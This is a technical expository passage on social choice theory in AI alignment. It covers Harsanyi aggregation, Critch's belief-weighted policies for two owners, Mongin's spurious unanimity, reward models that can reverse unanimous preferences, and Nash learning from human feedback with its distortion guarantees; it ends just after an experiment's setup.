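An assistant that uses a rule meant to be fairer than a weighted sum can fail to be Pareto optimal or stop being an expected-utility maximiser. The two researchers who share a computer for a night have payoffs of (5, 0) or (0, 5) if one of them gets all of it and (2, 2) if they split it. If their assistant scores each outcome by the lower of the two payoffs and maximises the expected score, it picks the split, which scores 2, over a coin toss for the whole night, which scores 0. Yet both researchers prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. If the assistant instead maximised the lower of the two expected payoffs, it would pick the coin toss. But it would then value the toss at 2.5 and each possible result at 0, and no expected-utility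 maximiser values a gamble above its best possible result.

The economist Peter Diamond thought cases like this counted against the second premise. If two people have equal claims to something that only one of them can have, tossing a coin seems better than just giving it to one of them, but an equally weighted sum gives both options the same value.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. An assistant that gives one researcher 99% of the weight satisfies every premise, and choosing the weights still seems to require an exchange rate between people's utilities. The philosopher John Broome, as Nebel describes his view, holds instead that we compare two people by deciding how much a benefit to one counts against a benefit to the other, so the weighted sum provides the comparison. This view still assumes that such comparisons are possible.

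Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem has little to do with utilitarianism. Utilities built from gambles show which risks a person would take for which outcomes. Someone may turn down an even bet on a large sum because they dislike risk, not because extra money would do them less good. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi by starting with a utilitarian who already ranks risk-free outcomes by a sum of utilities. If that ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's premises, his formula is a weighted version of the utilitarian's sum. Sen's distinction also matters in practice, because an AI developer who only observes people's choices between gambles can't tell dislike of risk from diminishing benefit.

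### When people's beliefs differ

Harsanyi's premises cover gambles whose odds everyone accepts, but people who share an AI system will often disagree about the odds. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out what Pareto optimality requires when a machine serves two owners who disagree in this way and makes observations before it acts.

Each owner judges a policy by the utility they expect from it, given their own beliefs. The machine may choose at random between policies at the start, which makes the attainable set convex. Every Pareto optimal policy therefore maximises

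w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights, where E₁ is an expectation under the first owner's beliefs and E₂ an expectation under the second's. (Critch uses the weak version of Pareto optimality, so one weight may be zero.) Each expectation is a sum over everything the machine might observe: the probability of each observation, times the expected utility given that observation. Once the machine has observed o, its choice affects only the part

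w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o],

so it should take the action that makes this part largest. In effect, it multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to what it has observed.

Suppose the owners start with equal weights. One gave an event a probability of 0.9, the other gave it 0.2, and the event occurs. The weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or about 0.82 and 0.18 after rescaling to add up to 1. If the event had not occurred, they would have become about 0.11 and 0.89. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, which shifts belief towards the hypothesis under which the evidence was more probable, but here the machine shifts priority towards the goals of the owner who predicted better.

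In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10% chance that it will look green, and Bob thinks these chances are reversed. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Splitting the cake evenly gives each only 20.

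A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy. If Alice's weight is r, giving her the cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r) and splitting it scores 20, whatever colour the robot sees. The robot therefore always splits the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, always gives it to Bob if r is lower, and always gives it to Alice if r is higher. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two options tie, but one owner still expects at most 20 however the robot chooses between them. With Critch's rule and equal starting weights, Alice's weight rises to 0.9 when the cake looks red, so giving her all of it scores 27, more than the 20 for splitting it.

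Small differences in forecasting accuracy can lead to large differences in weight. If two owners start with equal weights, and one gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.6 on each of 20 occasions while the other gives it 0.5, the first ends up with about 97% of the weight and the second with 3%. Both can welcome this arrangement at the start, since each expects to be the better forecaster, but the one who forecasts worse will later want to renegotiate.

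The result assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own in response. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she should learn from him before betting against him. Critch also warns that owners may misreport their beliefs or exaggerate their fallback options to get more from the machine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch worked, still thought the result might help against AI races, since rival developers could get a joint policy that each prefers to a simple compromise.

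### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both like the robot's policy only because they disagree about the cake's colour, and they can't both be right. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he imagines a poor country considering a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The others value that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing else. Mongin argues that an outsider judging on the country's behalf needs reasons, and can take them only from its people. Their reasons conflict, and their agreement alone isn't a reason to build the bridge.

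The duel mentioned earlier comes from *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004). Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each wants to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Suppose each puts his own chance at 90%. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so a machine that gave them equal weights and followed Critch's rule would arrange the duel. But whatever the true odds, one man will win and the other will die, so their utilities will add up to −4, compared with 0 if they don't fight.

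Mongin connects his objection to an impossibility theorem. Suppose a group must maximise expected utility with a single set of beliefs and a single utility function, as each member does, and that the members differ in both. If the group must share every strict preference that all its members have, it has to adopt one member's beliefs or one member's utilities outright. If it must also be indifferent whenever all its members are, and prefer any option that some members prefer and nobody opposes, no rule meets all the requirements. The theorem does not apply to Critch's machine because the machine has no single set of beliefs. It assesses each owner's utility with that owner's beliefs, which is why it can take both sides of a bet.

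Gilboa and colleagues keep the single set of beliefs and instead require the group to follow its members' unanimous preferences only when they all agree on the odds of each option's outcomes. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its beliefs must be a weighted average of theirs. Ruling out negative weights requires further conditions. With equal weights, the group gives each duellist a 50% chance of winning and prefers no duel.

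Averaging beliefs can give badly wrong answers when people have different information. Mongin's example is an urn with few white balls, say one in ten. Two people each draw a ball, privately look at it and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Anyone who drew a white ball says 10%, because the number is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 10%, every average of their estimates is 10%. But an observer who hears both estimates can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar problem for restricted unanimity, which can contradict what everyone would prefer after pooling their information. It adds that anyone who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the restriction also knows enough to pool the information.

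*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a more cautious requirement, under which a unanimous preference counts only if some single belief would justify it for everyone, whether or not anybody holds that belief. A one-dollar bet between two people on the future price of oil fails this test, because no single probability makes both sides of the bet attractive. A deal between an inventor and an investor can pass even if the inventor gives her start-up a 90% chance of success and the investor gives it 30%. He loses his $1 million investment if it fails and gains $5 million if it succeeds, while she risks none of her own money, so any probability of success above 1/6 justifies the deal for both. The duel fails, since the first man's chance of winning would have to be above 5/6 and below 1/6 at once. Critch's policy for the cake also fails, because for both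 owners to prefer it to splitting the cake, the probability of red would have to be above 2/3 for Alice and below 1/3 for Bob.

Mongin thinks that agreement can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics may support it for the first effect and put up with the second, while sentimentalists do the reverse. Mongin's argument seems to count too many agreements as spurious. A couple can sensibly buy a house that one of them wants for its garden and the other for its short commute, and neither has made a mistake, whereas at least one of the duellists has.

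Whether the objection applies to Critch's machine depends on why its designers want unanimity. If they want to find out what would be good for both owners, the owners' agreement to a bet is weak evidence, because the owners can't both be right. If the designers need a policy that both owners will sign, they have to go by what the owners believe when they sign it.

### Reward models that reverse a unanimous preference

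Reward models can violate unanimity even in simpler cases than duels and bets, such as when people compare two responses and all prefer the same one. If a developer could give every response its own score, independently of the others, and had complete comparisons, the Bradley-Terry fit would respect unanimous preferences. In practice, a reward model calculates scores from features of the responses so that it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

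Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest model of this kind. Each response has a list of numerical features. Each person's utility is a weighted sum of these features with that person's own weights. The reward r is also a weighted sum, but with a single set of weights. The Bradley-Terry fit chooses the reward weights that minimize a total loss, to which each preference for A over B adds log(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). Ge and colleagues prove that these weights can score B above A even when everyone prefers A. This can happen even with everyone's complete ranking, and it can also happen with a wide range of other convex loss functions.

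Their proof uses six responses, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that four are enough. In this example, the features are detail and accuracy, measured relative to response C. Two-thirds of people give detail a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 2. The other third dislike detail, with a weight of −1, and don't care about accuracy.

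| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Best-fitting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.88 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.52 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.0002 |

Everybody prefers D to C, but C gets the higher score. The two groups disagree about every other pair, and those pairs involve much larger differences, so they largely determine the fitted weights, which are about 0.35 for detail and 0.17 for accuracy. With these weights, D loses more from having less detail than it gains from being more accurate. (The majority likes D for its accuracy and the minority likes it for its brevity, so Mongin might call their agreement spurious.)

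### One person and three responses

A violation can occur without disagreement if the size of the weights is limited. In Hollender and Kraiczy's smallest example, one person compares three responses, and the fitted weights must form a vector of length 1. Suppose the person's own weights are 0.5 and 1, and the responses have features a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The person's utilities are 0.5, 0 and 0.005, so the person ranks a first, c second and b last.

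1. In the comparisons of a with b and a with c, nearly all of the difference is in the first feature. The person's own weights, shrunk to length 1, give a loss of about 0.5 on each of these comparisons. Weights of (1, 0) reduce this to about 0.31.
2. In the comparison of c with b, the features differ by only 0.01. The loss is about 0.69 whatever the weights are.
3. The best fit is therefore almost exactly (1, 0). It gives c a score of about −0.01 and b a score of 0, although the only person involved prefers c.

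Without the limit, the weights could grow while keeping the person's own proportions, and all three comparisons would come out right. Hollender and Kraiczy note that, under the Bradley-Terry loss, three responses that don't lie on a line can't produce a violation if the weights are unlimited and a best fit exists. But disagreement between people acts much like a limit. Larger weights reduce the loss for people on one side of a contested pair and increase it for people on the other, so the best weights stay small. Comparisons that are common or involve large differences then have the most influence on how training sets the weights.

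### Flexible models and balanced data

A more flexible reward model does not necessarily prevent these violations. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that they can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features. Their construction again has two groups, containing two-thirds and one-third of the people, and uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses for degree d, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

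These proofs fix the model first and then construct a set of responses that it handles incorrectly. A larger model might handle those responses correctly, and making it fail would take a larger set. The theorems therefore show that a model of any fixed size fails on some data, but they don't show how often a large reward model makes this mistake on real data.

Changing which responses are compared can guarantee that the best fit respects every unanimous preference, at least for linear rewards. The difference between two responses' features has a direction, which gives the proportions in which the features differ, and a length, which gives the size of the difference. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the guarantee holds, even for responses that nobody compared, if the differences between compared responses cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, and at least two people's weights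 point in different directions.

The proof is by contradiction. With such even data, each person's loss depends only on the length of the fitted weights and on how closely they line up with that person's weights. If the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference, we could tilt them towards the direction everyone prefers, without changing their length, so that they line up better with everyone's weights. This would lower everyone's loss, so the original weights weren't the best fit.

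Covering the directions evenly isn't enough if the differences vary in length, because violations can then occur with just two groups and two features. Developers can easily equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before calculating the loss. To even out the directions, they may have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how much data it would take to get close enough to even coverage.

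They think the guarantee is most useful when the "voters" are principles instead of people. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a written list of principles guides the comparisons between responses. If one response is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, a reward model that scores it lower is clearly wrong. Large groups of human raters, by contrast, agree unanimously on few pairs of responses.

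### The cost of imposing unanimity

Developers could also build the requirement into the fitting procedure. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that ranks the responses from the top down. For each place, it considers the responses that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most others by majority vote. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule based on majority preferences alone can guarantee that unanimous preferences are respected, so their rule also needs data on which preferences are unanimous.

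The rule works if each person's ranking fits a linear utility, but real rankings may not. If three responses have values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, no linear reward can put the middle one first, even if everyone likes it best. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measures how much correction a linear reward needs. It adds a separate correction to each response's score and looks for the smallest total correction that satisfies all the unanimous preferences, and the majority preferences as far as these don't form cycles. Each preferred response must score higher by at least a chosen margin η. The paper also notes a correctable error in the proof by Ge and colleagues.

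For m responses, the total correction never needs to exceed η⌊m²/4⌋, where η is the margin. With four responses and a margin of 1, for example, developers could ignore the features and use scores of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, a total correction of 4. In some cases, every method needs at least half this bound. The total correction therefore depends heavily on the chosen margin, and a small total doesn't by itself mean that the linear reward is nearly right.

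The corrections apply only to responses in the data, so a developer has to drop them to score new responses. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore tested the linear part alone. Their data came from groups of five people, each of whom had ranked four statements on a topic of public debate. In samples of 500 topics, the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. A version of their method that also penalises errors in the linear part reversed 0.44% and 1.7% respectively.

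A linear reward thus violates unanimity in real data, though not often. The improvement on majority preferences is much larger in absolute terms, but it appears to be measured on the same comparisons used for fitting. With 768 features and 2,000 statements, a method can fit those comparisons closely and still do worse on new ones.

### Are preferences the right basis for alignment?

Every method so far is based on the idea that an AI system should serve people's preferences. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this idea in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, that some values can't be placed on a common scale, and that a rational person needn't maximise expected utility. In their view, developers should align an AI system with standards that the people affected can agree on and that suit the system's social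 role, such as that of an assistant.

Mongin's criticism of the Pareto principle supports part of this. People may prefer to keep smoking even though quitting would be better for them, so a change that everyone prefers doesn't necessarily improve anyone's life. He also thinks that tastes have little force on their own. Liking books doesn't entitle someone to more public money for libraries, and he doesn't see why a taste should become decisive just because everyone shares it.

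One reply is that these arguments count against a narrow notion of preference. A person's ranking of outcomes, all things considered, already includes their values, and a smoker's may well put stopping first. This reply defends the theory but casts doubt on the practice, since a rater who quickly picks one of two responses probably isn't reporting a considered ranking.

Values that can't be put on a common scale are a more serious problem for Harsanyi's theorem than for unanimity. If a person can't compare two outcomes, the theorem's first premise fails and the weighted sum no longer follows. But a system can still use only the comparisons people are able to make, and avoid any option that everyone ranks below another.

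Role-based standards also don't remove the need to combine what different people want. Somebody has to choose the standards. If everyone affected must agree to them, each person can refuse a standard that they like less than having no agreement. People would then bargain over the standards, and the result would again depend on their fallbacks. The standards would also have to cover cases where all of a system's users want the same thing but the system's role gives it a reason to refuse. Refusing can be right, for instance when the users' plan would harm somebody else, but the reason then concerns people whose preferences the comparison left out.

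## Nash equilibrium as a target for training on human preferences

Developers who train a language model can't ask everyone affected to agree on its standards, so they usually take people's choices between pairs of responses and turn them into one score per response. No set of scores can match majority preferences that form a cycle, as in the earlier example with three people and three responses. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in the eighteenth century.

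Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that if no pair of responses ties, scores can agree with every majority preference exactly when those preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, the majority preferences rank the responses in a single order, and any scores that follow this order agree with them.

Cycles can be common. Three responses have six possible rankings, and about 6% of the ways to divide a population among those rankings produce a cycle. In the random models that Liu and colleagues study, with at least three raters, the chance of having no cycle shrinks exponentially with the number of responses. But a cycle among bad responses does little harm, because a well-trained model won't give those responses.

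### A game between two policies

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the reward model with a preference model. The preference model takes a prompt and two responses, y and y′, and estimates the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a randomly chosen person prefers y. Because it handles each pair separately, it can represent cyclic preferences.

The preference model then supplies the payoffs of a game. Each of two players chooses a policy. Both policies respond to the same prompt, and a player's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers that player's response:

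P(π ≻ π′) = the average of P(y ≻ y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′.

Training a policy towards the Nash equilibrium of this game is called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). The two payoffs add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum and the minimax theorem applies. The players also have the same options, so some policy π* is an equilibrium strategy for both. If both use it, each gets 1/2. Neither can gain by switching, so π* wins at least half the time against any rival. No policy can guarantee more than half, because a rival could copy it.

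Voting theorists had already studied the same rule. Germain Kreweras described it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984 under the name "maximal lotteries". A maximal lottery picks the winner of an election at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery over the candidates beats it on average in pairwise votes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (*Distortion of AI Alignment*, 2025) note that NLHF coincides with this rule when nothing limits how far the policy may move from its starting point.

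### Three types of people and three responses

Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of people. Each type has a firm preference between the options in one pair and chooses at random within the other pairs.

- Type 1 prefers response 2 to response 1. Its share of the population is 1/3 − ε.
- Type 2 prefers response 1 to response 3. Its share is 1/3 + ε/2.
- Type 3 prefers response 3 to response 2. Its share is also 1/3 + ε/2.

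Suppose ε is 1/30, so the shares are 30%, 35% and 35%. Response 2 then beats response 1 with probability 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65. By the same calculation, response 1 beats response 3 and response 3 beats response 2, each with probability 0.675, so the preferences form a cycle.

In a cycle of three, a player is indifferent between all the responses only if the opponent gives each one a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margin of response 2 over response 1 is 1/6 − ε/2, measured from one half, and the other two margins are 1/6 + ε/4. The equilibrium probabilities are therefore

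1/3 + ε/2 for response 1, 1/3 + ε/2 for response 2, and 1/3 − ε for response 3.

With ε = 1/30, the equilibrium probabilities are 35%, 35% and 30%. A reward model gives response 1 a slightly higher score than the others because it has the highest average win rate. A policy that maximises this score always gives response 1, although 65% of choices between responses 1 and 2 favour response 2. If ε were slightly negative, the policy would always give response 2, whereas the equilibrium changes smoothly as ε passes through zero.

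Munos and colleagues think the equilibrium reflects the diversity of preferences better. It does here, but it doesn't represent people in proportion to their numbers. Response 3 has the lowest probability, although the type that favours it is larger than type 1.

The contrast also depends on leaving out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If all pairs are equally common in the data, response 1 scores only about 0.07 more than response 2. If the starting model also gives each response a probability of one third, reward-based training with a penalty weight of 1 would leave all three probabilities between 32% and 35%. With a weight of 0.01, it would give response 1 a probability of about 96%.

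### Training towards the equilibrium

NLHF normally includes a drift penalty too. Munos and colleagues measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over responses y drawn from the trained policy π, where μ is the starting model. Each player's payoff falls by τ times their own policy's divergence and rises by τ times the opponent's, so the game remains constant-sum. With the penalty, it has exactly one equilibrium.

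At that equilibrium, each response's probability is its starting probability times exp(p/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where p is the chance that a person prefers it to a response from the equilibrium policy. The ideal policy in reward-based training has the same form, with the reward in place of p. Since p lies between 0 and 1, training can change one response's probability relative to another's by a factor of at most exp(1/τ), which is about 2.7 for τ = 1 and 22,000 for τ = 0.1. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any policy that is no further from the starting policy than it is.

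The algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps with a step size η that shrinks over time:

1. Mix the current policy with the starting model, by raising the current probability of each response to the power 1 − ητ, multiplying by the starting probability to the power ητ, and rescaling.
2. For each response, find the probability that a person prefers it to a response drawn from this mixture.
3. Multiply the mixture's probability for each response by exp(η × that probability), and rescale. The result is the new policy.

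A language model has too many possible responses to list, so developers sample one from the current policy and one from the mixture. They use the preference model to estimate the probability that the first would be preferred to the second. They then use that probability, minus the drift penalty, as the reward in reinforcement learning.

With many older algorithms for constant-sum games, only the average of the policies converges to the equilibrium. The individual policies may keep circling it, as players do in rock-paper-scissors when each responds to the other's last move. To use the average of 1,000 past policies, a developer would have to store 1,000 language models and pick one at random for each response. With Nash-MD, the final policy converges. After T steps, its divergence from the equilibrium of the penalised game is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), so with τ = 0.1 about 8,000 steps guarantee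 a divergence of at most 0.1. This guarantee covers the version that lists all responses, not the one that works with samples.

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, sort later algorithms by the same distinction. For example, SPPO and DNO have guarantees for the average policy, while INPO and COMAL have them for the final policy.

Munos and colleagues first tried NLHF on summarising text, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. Their best Nash-MD model won 59.8% of its comparisons with a reward-trained model. A model trained only to beat the fixed starting model won 14.8% of its comparisons with the reward-trained one, so training against an improving opponent evidently mattered. Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't establish that NLHF is better than reward-based training, because the two relied on different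 learned models of preference.

### When one response beats all the others

Without a drift penalty, the equilibrium policy always gives the same response if there is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Any policy that sometimes gave another response would lose on average to one that always gave the winner. This holds even if majority preferences among the other responses form a cycle. Conversely, if an equilibrium policy always gives y and there are no ties, y must be a Condorcet winner. Otherwise a majority would prefer some other response to y, and a rival policy could win more than half the time by giving that response. Liu and colleagues prove both directions, and also that an equilibrium policy mixes at least three responses when there is no Condorcet winner.

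Liu and colleagues then show that Condorcet winners become rare in a standard model of random rankings. Each rater picks a first choice with probabilities proportional to fixed weights, then picks each later choice from the remaining responses in the same way. With n responses and three raters, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. With many raters, it falls nearly in proportion to 1/n. They conclude that NLHF is likely to preserve minority preferences even without a drift penalty.

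That conclusion depends heavily on the model. The weights must stay within a fixed range however many responses there are, so the best response is at most a fixed number of times as attractive as the worst. But most of the strings a language model could produce are nonsense that everyone would rank last, and adding more of them doesn't make a good response more likely to be beaten. And if 51% of people have the same favourite answer to a political question, that answer is a Condorcet winner, so NLHF always gives it and never gives the answers that the other 49% prefer.

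A Condorcet winner isn't obviously the right choice. Liu and colleagues describe five raters, two of whom rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, while the other three rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 3 is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by three votes to two. A reward model scores response 1 highest, because it wins seven of its ten comparisons and response 3 wins six. Liu and colleagues count this as a defect of reward models, but all five raters rank response 1 first or second, whereas two rank response 3 last. Voting theorists have argued for more than two centuries about whether to prefer the majority's choice, as NLHF does, or the option with the best average record.

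### Efficient for whom?

The players in this game are policies, in practice versions of the same language model. Because the people who supply the comparisons aren't players, the equilibrium doesn't mean that they have reached a compromise none of them would leave, or that a rater couldn't gain by misreporting a preference. Cai and colleagues interpret an aligned policy in this framework as one that no rival dominates in comparisons, and treat strategic reporting by raters as a problem of mechanism design.

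Every outcome of a constant-sum game is Pareto optimal for the two players, so requiring Pareto optimality between them rules nothing out. Requiring it for the raters can rule out some policies, and whether a maximal lottery meets that requirement follows partly from its definition.

A maximal lottery never gives a response y if everyone prefers some other response x. A policy that sometimes gives y can be changed to give x instead.

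1. Anyone who prefers y to some third response also prefers x to it, so x does at least as well as y against every third response.
2. x also does better than y against x and against y.
3. The changed policy therefore wins more than half the time against the original, which is impossible if the original is an equilibrium.

The argument still holds if people choose somewhat randomly, as long as each person is more likely to choose a response the more they like it. An exact equilibrium thus avoids the unanimity failures of reward models. With a drift penalty, y keeps some probability if the starting model could produce it, but training lowers that probability relative to x's.

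A similar argument rules out a rival policy whose response every rater would prefer more than half the time. A randomly chosen rater would then also prefer the rival's response more than half the time, so the rival would win.

However, a maximal lottery can be inefficient in expected utility. Suppose three people value four responses as follows:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
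| Person 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

Two of the three people prefer D to A, two prefer D to B, and two prefer D to C. NLHF therefore always gives D, which is worth 2 to each person. Choosing A, B or C at random would be worth 11/3 (about 3.67) to each. Everyone would prefer that lottery, but the comparisons don't show this because they don't record how much more people like their favourites than D. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons would pick D too.

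### The cost of losing intensity

Gölz and colleagues measured how much this loss of information can reduce average utility. In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the person chooses between responses by the Bradley-Terry formula, where a response x with utility u(x) has the score b × u(x). A higher b makes choices more reliable. With b = 5, a person chooses a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 about 99% of the time, and a response with utility 0.1 over one with utility 0 about 62% of the time.

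Some randomness in people's choices helps, because they choose more consistently when their preferences are strong, but consistency isn't proportional to strength. Suppose b is 5 and a fifth of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value response A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Response A then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the minority almost always votes for it while the majority votes against it only slightly more often than not. Its average utility is 0.20, while that of every other response is 0.08. If the group sizes are adjusted slightly so that every pair splits evenly, no method that gets one comparison per person can identify response A.

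The distortion of a method is the best average utility that any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility the method reaches, in the worst case. For NLHF with unlimited data it is

(b/2) × (1 + exp(−b)) / (1 − exp(−b)),

which is about 1.08 for b = 1, 2.5 for b = 5 and 5 for b = 10. No method can guarantee less if each person provides a single comparison. The proof that NLHF does no worse than this is short. For b = 5 it goes as follows.

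1. For any person, the chance of choosing x over y exceeds one half by at most 1.25u(x) − 0.493u(y). The first number is the steepest slope of the choice curve, and the second is how far the curve rises above one half when the utilities differ by 1.
2. The bound is linear, so it also holds for averages over people and over responses.
3. Let x come from the NLHF policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility. The NLHF policy wins at least half the time, so 1.25 times its average utility is at least 0.493 times the best average utility.
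4. The best average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493, or about 2.5, times the average utility of NLHF.

Reward-based training has weaker guarantees. Without a limit on drift, its distortion for large b is at least about b and at most about b²/4. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in b. Gölz and colleagues show that the same results hold for direct preference optimisation. The exponential growth can arise when most comparisons involve a response that the trained policy can hardly use. The reward model then fits those comparisons closely and may misjudge the responses that the policy can choose between. Their example requires comparison data very different from the starting model's output. They leave open how large the distortion can be when the comparisons come from the starting model itself, which is often the case.

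### Is the equilibrium too pessimistic?

An NLHF policy is designed to do well against whichever rival would beat it most often, although users may never see that rival's responses. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, doubt that such a pessimistic objective is always the right one for training. In the example with five raters, response 1 would win 70% of the time against a rival that chose evenly between the other two responses. Response 3 would win only 60% against a rival that chose evenly between responses 1 and 2, but NLHF picks it because it never loses a majority vote.

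The bound on distortion gives a reason to accept this drawback. The policy with the highest average utility is one of the possible rivals, but nobody knows which one. A policy that is protected against every rival is also protected against that one. Step 3 of the proof uses this fact.

In many cases NLHF also requires little extra training. Koriyama and Liang prove that the NLHF solution stays close to a reward-based solution when giving each response a single score nearly captures people's preferences. In that case, the first step of a natural NLHF algorithm, starting from the reference model, gives almost exactly the reward-based solution. The second step adds nearly all of the correction for cyclic preferences, so developers may need only two rounds of expensive training.

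### Different policies for different groups

Particular groups can do badly even when a guarantee holds for the average person. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses this problem for systems that have information about their users, such as their settings or previous conversations. A user may belong to several groups at once, such as young people, parents and experts, and when many groups overlap there are too many combinations to train separately for each.

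Their algorithm keeps one set of response probabilities per group. It gives each user a weighted mixture of the sets for that user's groups, and each comparison updates all of those sets. With enough data, the policy meets the NLHF distortion bound for every group at once. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group shrinks.

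Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person in the training data. They compared each policy with the best single lottery for each of six groups. For the worst-off group, that lottery's average rating was 1.28 times that of NLHF, 1.12 times that of serving a coffee at random, and 1.08 times that of the group-based policy. NLHF raised average welfare across the population but lowered it for several groups. In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. The ratios for the worst-off group were 1.36 for NLHF and 1.07 for the group-based policy. Both tests have only a handful of options, so they illustrate the problem but are a weaker guide to its size in a deployed model.

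### Offering several responses

A system that knows nothing about its users can instead offer each of them several responses to choose from. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, count a set of k responses as winning if the user likes at least one of them as much as a rival's single response. They prove that the best win rate a model can guarantee is k/(k + 1), which is two-thirds with two responses, 80% with four and 90% with nine.

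Drawing several responses from an NLHF policy may not help. If 51% of people prefer response A and 49% prefer response B, NLHF always gives A. A user who prefers B still prefers it to two copies of A, so the win rate against B stays at 51%.

Cai and Zheng reach the best guarantee with a game between k + 1 players. Each player submits one response, and a player's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers it to all k others. When all players use the same policy at equilibrium, each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, by symmetry. No rival policy could do better against k copies of it, so the copies win at least k/(k + 1) of the time.

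In the example with k = 2, the equilibrium policy gives A with probability 0.505. A rival that always gives B wins only if the user prefers B and both draws are A, which happens 12.5% of the time (0.49 × 0.505²). The two draws win the other 87.5%, well above the guaranteed two-thirds.

This variety is a disadvantage if the user sees only one response. A policy trained to give two responses guarantees a win rate of only one-third when it gives one, compared with one-half for NLHF. Training is also harder, because a game with three or more players is no longer a two-player constant-sum game. Cai and Zheng note that nobody has a general proof that policies trained against copies of themselves will reach the equilibrium.

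### Errors in the preference model

All these guarantees concern what people actually prefer, but training uses a preference model's estimates. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) studies how errors in these estimates affect methods that leave the language model unchanged. One method, Best-of-Nash, draws 64 responses to a prompt from the base model and has a preference model compare all 2,016 pairs. It then solves for the equilibrium by linear programming and draws the final response from the equilibrium probabilities. A second method, Nash mirror descent, approximates the same equilibrium faster through repeated updates.

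They tested both on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. A language model judged the results against reference answers, with draws counting as half a win.

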